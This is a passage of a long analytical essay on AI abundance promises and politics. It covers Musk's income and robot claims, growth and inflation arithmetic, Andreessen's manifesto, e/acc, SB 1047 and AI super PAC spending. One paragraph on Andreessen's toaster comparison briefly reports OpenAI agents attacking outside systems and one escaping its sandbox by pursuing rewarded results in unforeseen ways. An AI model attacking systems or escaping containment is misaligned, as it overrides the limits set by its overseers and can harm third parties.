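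His other explanation is that xAI's approach is safer. He wants an AI that seeks the truth and is as curious as possible, because he thinks it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. But curiosity is a poor substitute for the docility that I. J. Good set as a condition, since scientists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments. xAI's record also weakens his safety claim. Shortly before the Grok 4 launch, its chatbot praised Hitler on X after the company changed its instructions.

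In August 2024 Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk's company xAI would have had to comply, but so would the rivals that were ahead of it. His support is therefore weaker evidence of his sincerity than it looks, though it is consistent with what he had been saying since 2017.

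Musk himself puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 20%. By Jones's estimates, a person who is already comfortable should not accept that risk for any amount of wealth, though a much longer life might justify it. Musk's promise of medical care therefore matters more to his case than his promise of income.

### If half of everything were free

Anyone who promises abundance, as Altman does when he says intelligence will cost little more than electricity, has to account for the things that do not get cheaper. Suppose people spend half their money on goods such as clothes and software, which machines then become able to make for nothing, and half on services such as nursing and teaching, which still take as much human work as before. Suppose also that people want the two in fixed proportions, so that twice as many clothes are no use without twice as much nursing.

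Once the goods are free, everyone who used to make them can move into services. This doubles the number of people providing services, so output of services doubles, and output of free goods can double to match. Real output has then doubled, but it can't rise further however capable the machines become, because every worker already provides services, which machines can't improve. This is the bottleneck objection to an intelligence explosion, applied to the whole economy.

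Fixed proportions are the harshest assumption. Economists measure how readily people switch towards what has become cheaper with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of the first half falls to a fraction p of what it was, real output is multiplied by

(½·p^(1 − σ) + ½)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is exactly 1 the formula becomes 1/√p. The table shows how many times larger output gets.

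| How readily people switch | 10 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Somewhat (σ = ½) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Enough to keep spending half on each (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| More than that (σ = 2) | 5.5 | 500 | No limit |

History suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1 for broad groups of goods. When food became cheap, people did not spend most of their income on it. About two in five American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Meanwhile, health care grew from about 5% of the US economy in 1960 to about 18% now. The economist William Baumol explained this in the 1960s with the example of a string quartet, which takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. As other work becomes more productive, wages rise everywhere, so the performance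 becomes relatively more expensive. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017 and concluded that growth may depend less on what people get good at than on what is essential and hard to improve.

Musk's answer to this is Tesla's Optimus robot. A good enough robot could turn a patient over in bed, which a chatbot can't, and nursing would then move into the half that gets cheaper. This makes his promise more complete than one that relies on software alone, but it depends on a product that does not yet work well enough to sell in large numbers. In January 2025 Tesla aimed to build several thousand robots that year. In December 2026 Musk expected to have a useful robot that Tesla could make at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), which described nearly everything in his talk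 as a target rather than something already delivered.

According to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, Musk said that demonstrations are fairly easy, but building a robot that works reliably for a long time with no engineer watching is very hard. A robot's hand has to be durable as well as dexterous because, unlike a human hand, it can't repair itself. Even when the Fremont line reaches a million robots a year, the effect will be modest at first. If each robot matched a human worker's performance for 120 hours a week, a year's production would do the work of three million full-time employees, or about 2% of the American workforce.

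### Land, status and printed money

Some things, such as land in central London, would stay scarce even if robots could do every job. If everyone's income rose tenfold and the number of houses there stayed the same, the same people would probably live in them and pay ten times as much. Part of the gain from cheap goods would go to landowners.

Land is less fixed than this suggests. Robots could build taller buildings, and self-driving cars would make long commutes less unpleasant, so more places would become good substitutes for the city centre. But zoning laws often prohibit taller buildings even where robots could build them, so the supply-side abundance programme may do more for housing than superintelligence.

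A universal high income will buy health and comfort but not high status, which is scarce by definition. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that as people get richer, a larger share of their spending goes on "positional goods", whose value depends on how many other people have them. A degree from the best university, for example, is worth less if everyone has one. The medical care Musk promises is not a positional good in this sense, because a cancer treatment works just as well when the neighbours get it too.

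Musk has also argued that governments could issue the money for people's incomes without causing inflation, because AI and robots would increase output faster than the supply of money. There is a standard equation for this:

M·V = P·Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V is how often each dollar is spent in a year, P is the price level and Y is real output. If V stays the same, prices do not rise as long as Y grows at least as fast as M. So Musk is right in principle, and the remaining question is how much new money his condition would allow.

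Americans hold about $23 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar forms of money. Giving 270 million adults $50,000 each would take $13.5 trillion, which would increase the money supply by almost 60% in a year. To keep prices from rising, output would have to grow by about the same percentage. If output grew by 10%, several times the normal rate, the money supply could grow by only $2.3 trillion, or about $8,500 per adult. Even that assumes that the government creates all the new money, whereas today banks create most of it by lending. At any growth rate observed in a rich country, printing money can't pay for a high income.

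The extra goods also have to arrive by the time people spend the money, and they have to be the goods that people want. If people spend the money on rent, rents go up even if the average price level stays flat. New money has a cost even when it causes no inflation. Without it, prices would have fallen and everyone with savings in dollars would have gained, so the government would in effect be taxing those savers to pay everyone else. This transfer may be a good idea, but the people who would lose by it will probably object.

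### Who owns the robots

Musk's promise depends more on sharing in the United States and more on new production in the world as a whole. American income already comes to about $115,000 a year per adult, so the United States could give everyone a fairly high income now if it divided the total equally and production did not fall, though it surely would. The whole world could not do the same, because output per person would have to rise about three and a half times to reach the American level. Musk also promised better medical care to everyone in the world, and most people could not get it without new production.

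People can get a share of what machines produce in four ways: as customers who pay lower prices, as workers, as owners, or through taxes and public spending. Tesla's master plan relies on lower prices. It promises "economic growth shared by all" through products that are affordable and available at scale, and it doesn't mention transfers. Cheap products are a benefit, but people with no income can't buy them.

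At the December meeting, Musk also offered work and ownership. He said an Uber driver could manage a fleet of self-driving cars and a builder could lead a team of Optimus robots. Tesla opened orders for the Cybercab in November at $29,990, so a fleet of ten would cost the driver about $300,000. If every driver ran ten cars, either people would have to take ten times as many rides or nine in ten drivers would need other work. Ownership of companies is also concentrated, with the richest tenth of American households owning roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

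Musk told the White House reporters that jobs have always changed. He said that "computer" was once a job title and that nobody misses calculating interest by hand all day. This reassurance about jobs conflicts with his promise of unlimited abundance. If machines can also do the new jobs, the comparison with past changes fails, which was Mowshowitz's reply to Altman. If they can't, people will still have jobs, but the work that needs them will limit abundance, as in the nursing example.

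Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this conflict in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Wages can rise for a long time while machines take over one task after another, because people become more valuable in the tasks that are left. If machines take over all of them, wages collapse, since no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Output grows fastest in the scenarios where most people can no longer earn much from work, so universal high income would require transferring money to them.

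A universal high income would be affordable. American employees receive about half of national income as pay and benefits. If output tripled and wages disappeared, a tax of about one-sixth of the new total would replace everything employees now earn, and the owners of the machines would still be far richer than they are today. Altman proposed a plan of this kind in 2021, with taxes on companies and land.

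Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, proposed a dividend in an essay published six days before Tesla's meeting. According to Cailian Press, he wants the state to collect part of the extra wealth that comes from replacing workers with AI and divide it equally among all citizens. He thinks people have a right to it as joint heirs of the civilisation that AI learned from. His dividend looks much like a basic income, but Feng explains why the owners should pay for it, which Musk does not.

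It is less clear what would make companies or governments pay for a universal high income. Companies now share their income with workers because they need labor and workers can strike, and governments need taxpayers. Both needs shrink if machines do the work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who can fund the state this way often neglect the people, though Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, saves the money for its citizens. Contrary to what some people argue, the need for customers would not force companies to support incomes, because no company gains by handing out money that people will mostly spend elsewhere, and rich owners can buy from one another.

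That leaves voting. In a democracy, a majority who have lost their wages have an obvious reason to vote for a tax, and their position is stronger if they do it before the owners become much more powerful. But voters can only tax companies that their own government can reach. Rich countries give about 0.3% of their income as foreign aid, so a person in a poor country that makes no robots has little reason to count on a share.

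Musk's conduct does not suggest that he would push for one. In early 2025 he led the Trump administration's campaign to cut federal spending, which dismantled USAID, the agency that paid for medicine in many poor countries. He considered the agency wasteful, which is compatible with expecting machines to cure everyone later, but he chose to save money that was already available to improve poor people's medical care. He has also sought more control over Tesla's robots. In October 2025 he told investors that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" unless he kept strong influence over it, and the share award gives him the votes for each part as soon as he earns it.

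### Growth models and the figures so far

Optimistic models of growth assume that machines can replace people in every task, including making more machines. Output then depends only on how many machines there are, and the economy grows at a rate of

s·A − δ

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest in machines, A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Take a robot that costs $25,000, does $50,000 worth of work a year and lasts five years. Then A is 2 and δ is 0.2. If owners reinvest 20% of output, the economy grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years. The US economy has usually grown by 2 or 3% a year.

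The weak point is A, because a robot's work is worth $50,000 only while there is plenty for it to do and enough land, metal and electricity to do it with. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. They found growth of 30% a year plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but thought that nobody should be highly confident of it.

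In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. He estimated that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving on those tasks at about 14% of their cost. Multiplying that saving by the share of tasks gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. Kanchwala cites his resulting estimate that AI will raise output by only about 1% by 2035.

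His inputs are out of date, because he took the savings from experiments with early chatbots, and AI agents now do work that nobody was measuring then. But even if AI took over half of all tasks and halved their cost, multiplying the two figures as he does would give a gain of only 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. That would roughly double American growth, which would be wonderful by ordinary standards but nowhere near the end of scarcity. His method works best for small changes, so it can't rule out the robot economy that optimists predict, but it does show that their prediction requires nearly every task to become nearly free.

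Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect people's use of AI to lag decades behind its abilities in much of the economy. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Since the paper was published, AI's abilities have advanced much faster than the word "normal" suggests. The argument about adoption has held up better, and it is consistent with Altman's admission about the inertia of the economy.

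Official figures show that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew by roughly 2% a year in the first half of the 2020s, close to its average of about 2.1% since 1947. At that average rate, it doubles in 33 years. The recent figure may understate future gains, because companies spend heavily on a new technology before they learn to use it well. It also leaves out much of the value of free services. Still, if universal high income were close, it should show up first in productivity.

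The trend in labour's share of income runs against Musk's promise. Employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58% of US gross domestic income in 1970 to a little over half in the early 2020s. Most of that decline came before chatbots were in use, so AI can't be the main cause. But the decline means owners were already receiving a growing share of American income while productivity was rising at its usual pace.

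## Marc Andreessen's manifesto and the campaign against AI regulation

Marc Andreessen promises much the same abundance as Musk, but he opposes paying everyone an income. He thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", and he expects cheap goods and new jobs to spread the gains if governments don't interfere. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, which owns stakes in many AI companies. In 2023 he published two essays that used the promise of abundance to argue against regulation. Two years later he and his partner Ben Horowitz were funding election campaigns to keep AI rules light.

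### The two essays

Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on a16z's website in June 2023, a week after hundreds of AI experts warned of human extinction from AI. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He argued that intelligence improves almost everything people do and that AI provides more of it, so developing AI is "a moral obligation".

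Andreessen then addressed five fears about AI. He thought AI would not kill people, because people own and control it and it has no more goals than a toaster. He considered the campaign against harmful content a cover for censorship. He argued that AI would not cause mass unemployment, because lower prices leave customers with money to spend on other things, which creates jobs. He also rejected the claim that it would worsen inequality, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone. He accepted only the fear that criminals and terrorists would misuse AI, and thought that existing laws and AI-powered defences could deal with them. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI, so he wanted the United States to drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

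Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster has held up badly. In 2023 he asked, fairly, what testable hypothesis people who feared AI could offer. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked outside computer systems, and one escaped from its sandbox. An AI system can do such things without being alive if its training rewards results and it is skilled enough to find a way to get them that its makers didn't foresee. These incidents fall far short of extinction, but they are the kind of evidence he said was missing.

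He also questioned his opponents' motives. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for the two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol: Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and criminals who sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers usually win, and that AI rules would end up protecting large companies from competition. He counted anyone paid to warn about AI as a probable bootlegger. By that standard he is one too, on the side opposing rules, since a16z profits if the companies it invests in face few of them. But he added that people should judge the arguments on their merits, which applies to his own as well.

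The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), is a list of beliefs published in October 2023. Discourse analysts have since compared it with Altman's and Amodei's writing. Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep an economy growing forever, because populations are shrinking and resources are limited.

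Most economists would agree with that much. The standard way to divide up growth is

g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1 − α)·g_L

where g_Y is the growth of output, g_K the growth of machines and buildings, g_L the growth of labour, and g_A whatever is left, which economists attribute mostly to technology. The number α is about a third. Doubling the machines each worker has therefore raises output per worker by only about 26%, and the next 26% takes twice as many extra machines. Robert Solow, who devised this method, found in 1957 that technology explained about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

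A rule against a particular technology doesn't necessarily reduce growth. The United States phased out leaded petrol, which Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of 824 million points. That is a heavy loss if intelligence drives progress, as Andreessen thinks it does. The example also weakens his claim that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He bases the claim on Nordhaus's estimate of how little innovators keep of the value they create, which leaves out harm to people who never bought the product.

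Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices. If intelligence and energy became "too cheap to meter", he writes, physical goods would become as cheap as pencils. He wants everyone in the world to use as much energy as Americans do, and then to increase that amount a thousandfold. Americans use about 9.4 kilowatts each, counting all fuels. At a thousand times that rate, eight billion people would release about 75,000 terawatts of heat. That is more than half of what the Earth now absorbs from the Sun, and it would warm the planet by roughly 30°C. Nuclear fission and fusion, his preferred sources, would not prevent this, because the heat comes from using the energy, not from carbon emissions.

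Andreessen's argument becomes political when he lists his enemies, which include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and above all the precautionary principle, the idea that people should prove a new technology safe before using it widely. He believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". This is the cost-of-delay argument without the calculation of risk that Bostrom attached to it. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) objected that Andreessen ignored the lives AI might end. By Andreessen's reasoning, anyone who speeds AI up is responsible for the deaths it causes. The word "any" is also wrong, because a law against using AI to make fake pornography of real people doesn't delay cancer drugs.

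Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was about to appear at Schumer's forum on AI. Another Axios article, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), argued that the manifesto went too far near the end. Andreessen has not disowned the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 his firm republished a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

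### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first two are Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Their owners helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants AI to progress as fast as possible. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much of the research on AI safety. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google. Verdon's company, Extropic, has raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

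Verdon also bases the movement on thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he published as Jezos, starts from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter receiving energy from outside tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and turn it into waste heat. Verdon argues that life does this, that intelligent life does it better, and that markets and civilisations do it better still. He concludes that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations and that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process.

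England's work builds on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy, or disorder, that a process creates, and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop warms the cloth slightly. For an ordinary shot, the chance that the cloth gives back the heat and the ball rolls in reverse is about e^(−10^20), so nobody will ever see it happen.

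England used this to compare two states that a system might end up in. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the website Less Wrong, finds no mistakes in England's mathematics but explains why it can't support Verdon's conclusion. The relative likelihood of the two states depends on four things: how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could go back, how much energy it dissipates in getting there, and how consistently it does so. Only the last two concern dissipation, and the others can outweigh them. Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life. A tree in a sealed plot of soil dissipates no more sunlight than the bare soil would, because all the light eventually becomes heat. England's equations also require a source of energy outside the system, and as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole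 has none.

Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what people should do. Everyone dies, but it doesn't follow that doctors should hasten death. The Less Wrong essay adds that a person who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. Nobody needs to accelerate the growth of civilisation if the universe makes it inevitable, and if people can choose a different future, they need an ethical reason to prefer this one.

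Verdon's better argument has little to do with thermodynamics. He holds that officials understand a complicated economy through crude models, so they will usually regulate it badly, while competing firms can try many things and keep what works. Andreessen makes the same point with help from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Verdon supports it with a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. If competitors grow at different fixed rates r, the average rate r̄ rises according to

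dr̄/dt = Var(r)

so more variety means faster improvement. But "improvement" here only means faster growth, and the theorem applies equally well to drug-resistant bacteria. It also assumes that one competitor's failure leaves the others alive. If each of a hundred experiments has a 1% chance of destroying everything, the chance of surviving them all is only 37%. Trial and error is a good way to develop chatbots and a bad way to find out whether a superintelligence is safe.

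Verdon and Andreessen disagree about whom accelerating AI should serve. Andreessen insists that the machines work for people. Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning he doesn't mind if machines eventually replace humans. Voters might reasonably want to know which of these futures a politician means when promising to accelerate AI.

### The fight over SB 1047

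In 2024, California's SB 1047 gave the opponents of AI regulation their first big test. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to cover AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, hire auditors, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

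a16z campaigned against the bill, and so did OpenAI, Google and Meta. They rarely mentioned curing disease or ending scarcity. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of California, and that rules on the most capable models affect national security and should come from Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford whose start-up a16z had funded, wrote that it would hurt universities, small firms and developers who publish their models for anyone to use. Some investors told founders that they could go to prison if someone misused their software. That was misleading, because the early text threatened only developers who knowingly lied to the state about safety, and Wiener later removed the threat.

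The complaint about published models was the strongest of these, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. The complaint about small firms was weak, since few could spend $100 million training one model. After the amendments, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

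Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill judged models by size instead of by how people used them, so it might miss a small but dangerous model and give the public a false sense of security. His objection resembles Verdon's point about crude models, though Newsom drew a different conclusion. A year later he signed the state's narrower transparency law. Arguments about abundance contributed very little to the defeat of SB 1047. The main arguments were about cost, legal detail and who should regulate, with competition from China as a supporting argument.

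### Vance, the Action Plan and China

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, citing his friendlier attitude to start-ups, cryptocurrency and AI. Andreessen said the last straw was President Biden's proposal to tax gains on unsold investments. The tax would have hit venture capitalists especially hard. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government.

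Three weeks later, in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also echoed the argument about bootleggers, suggesting that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the company.

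Vance promised ordinary people more modest gains than Altman or Musk did. He expected AI to make workers more productive and better paid, and he denied that it would replace them, but he promised nothing like an end to scarcity.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, came closer to a promise of abundance. It referred to a "new golden age of human flourishing" and compared AI to an industrial revolution and a renaissance at once. But its full title begins "Winning the Race", and most of its measures, from faster permits to exports of American AI, are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. It also directed agencies to test advanced models for national security risks and to support research into how they work, measures that assume AI carries some risk.

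The race with China is a serious reason to be careful about slowing down, but it doesn't support everything the campaign wanted. A law that makes it harder to steal a model would help the United States stay ahead. Letting developers give models away, as Andreessen wanted, might not help, because Chinese companies can download them too.

### Overriding the states

With no federal law in place, the industry mainly targeted the states, whose legislators had proposed hundreds of AI bills. The table shows how far each attempt to override the states got and what its backers offered in exchange.

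| Attempt | Effect on state laws | New federal rules in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI rules | None | Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and threats to withhold funds | None | Has no power to cancel state laws by itself |
| Draft House bill, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws about developing models | Disclosure of catastrophic risks, audits twice a year | Opposition from unions, consumer groups and House Democrats |
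| Draft Senate bill, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Still a draft when Reuters reported it |

Supporters argued throughout that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that the confusion would help China. The expense is real, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. This is a good reason to have one federal law, but the 2025 proposals would have limited state regulation without replacing it. Republican governors and attorneys general objected along with Democrats, partly because their states already had laws to protect children and musicians from AI fakes.

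Later proposals to override state AI laws included stricter federal rules. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about "the dangers of advanced AI". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators were offering the government the power to block a model's release as part of a deal to override state laws, although Andreessen's allies had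 set out to prevent strict rules.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, opponents of state AI rules started Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the PAC began with about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The PAC wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that the PAC meant to punish legislators who pushed for state rules.

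The plan came from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a super PAC called Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who was critical of crypto, and other politicians took note. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the model as building a huge fund, then using it to reward friends and punish opponents in both parties. Supporters of stricter rules also copied it, founding a rival network called Public First. Amodei gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

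Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's transparency law for large AI developers, and who ran for Congress in 2026. The group said that laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. But one of its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company with contracts in immigration enforcement. This was a strange complaint, since the group's donors include a Palantir co-founder. It suggests that the group's strategists didn't expect arguments for light regulation or abundance to persuade voters in Manhattan.

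Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million, about 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Both got a poor return. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost. Leading the Future removed a legislator without defeating his policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

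After that it became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest sum was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, won the races that were never in doubt, and spent most of their money in competitive races supporting candidates who lost. Brown won an Ohio Senate seat in the same election.

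These results are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Spending on safe seats can also make sense, because a donor can gain allies in Congress by supporting candidates who are likely to win anyway. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, but its purpose was to frighten legislators, and they had less reason to fear it after November. Altman himself said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

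Brockman's part in this is hard to reconcile with the limits on superintelligence that he and Altman proposed on 30 November. Those limits are compatible with wanting one national law for everything else, but the RAISE Act was aimed at the most capable models, and enforcing the limits would require incident reports like the ones it mandates.

### Data centres and the other abundance

The candidates talked about data centres more than about AI policy. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November, including 21 in Ohio. Voters decided against data centres in all but one. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns banned them entirely. Four more banned any that use over 25 megawatts, which is tiny by the industry's standards, since OpenAI's Stargate programme would need 400 sites of that size for the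 10 gigawatts it originally planned.

Opponents had to organise to get these measures on the ballot, so the places that voted were probably more hostile to data centres than average. Some of the votes were also only advisory. But in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats win. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, quotes Democratic senator Ed Markey, who expects technology executives to receive a great many subpoenas.

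Many people who want to build more of everything were on the other side. The legal obstacles that Klein and Thompson want to remove with their supply-side abundance programme are serious. American power projects completed in recent years typically took almost five years from requesting a grid connection to producing electricity. A government that makes transmission lines easier to build helps both data centres and wind farms.

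The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that this programme gives the large AI firms a convenient case for permits and subsidies. Federal policy in 2025 supports this claim. The AI Action Plan proposed exempting many data centres from environmental review and offering them federal land, while the administration stopped leasing offshore areas for new wind farms. These policies help data centres get energy while making it scarcer for other customers.

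Subsidies are a separate matter from permits, since a tax exemption doesn't remove zoning rules or speed up approval. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, or about $100 for each Texan. A local organiser told her that people saw officials close schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". The exemption moves the cost to other taxpayers, who may never get the cheap intelligence that is supposed to compensate them.

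The reply to AI Now is that building more is good whether or not Altman is right about superintelligence, because people need homes and electricity either way. If AI companies turn out to have ordered too much power, others can use it. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, is also one of the country's best-known legislators on supply-side abundance, and has spent years making it legal to build apartments near public transport. Building more is compatible with regulating dangerous technology, and Wiener evidently thinks so too.

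Andreessen has been less consistent. His 2020 essay "It's Time to Build" blamed America's housing shortage on people who didn't want to build. In 2022 he and his wife wrote to the town of Atherton, California, where they had a home, to object strongly to a plan that would have allowed apartment buildings. Like the voters of Granville and Piqua, they were opposing construction where they lived.

They may also have better reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among their concerns. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of twelve other states, pays power stations to be available at times of high demand. In a 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. The grid's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost to data centres,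 and households pay part of it. A large customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed cost of lines that have spare capacity, but Ohio's grid was short of supply.

Developers could pay for the problem they cause. In 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new data centres of more than 25 megawatts in one large utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. Voters elsewhere in the state chose bans anyway. They may distrust such arrangements, care more about noise, water and land, or see little benefit for themselves. Trapnell mentions jobs and property tax revenue among the benefits, but a data centre that takes thousands of workers to build often needs only a hundred or so to run.

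### What over-regulation has cost

The campaign has a better case than its advertisements suggest, because governments have killed people by being too careful. Andreessen's favourite example is nuclear power. Coal causes about 25 deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear power causes about 0.03. On those figures, a large reactor that replaces coal saves nearly 200 lives a year. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because of pollution from the coal plants that ran in their place.

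Andreessen overstates the precautionary principle's role in the decline of nuclear power. He says that people invented it to stop nuclear power, but the German officials who developed it in the early 1970s were mainly worried about air pollution. High interest rates, slow growth in demand and bad management also hurt the American nuclear industry. Still, regulators kept changing the requirements while plants were under construction, which made them slower and more expensive to build.

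Medicine offers more evidence. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs work, and the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half. Officials have a reason to be too strict, because the public blames them for deaths caused by a drug they approved but hardly notices deaths that a rejected drug would have prevented. If they give the first kind of death ten times as much weight, they will reject a drug that saves nine people for every one it kills. But Congress acted in 1962 because of thalidomide, a sedative that injured some 10,000 babies around the world. It harmed few in the United States, where a reviewer named Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it.

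The closest comparison with AI is probably the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that after it took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps were no loss, but small developers had to bear costs that Google could easily afford. A broad AI law could do the same. Colorado passed one in 2024 that covered companies using AI to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing, but postponed it because even the governor who signed it thought it might hold back small firms.

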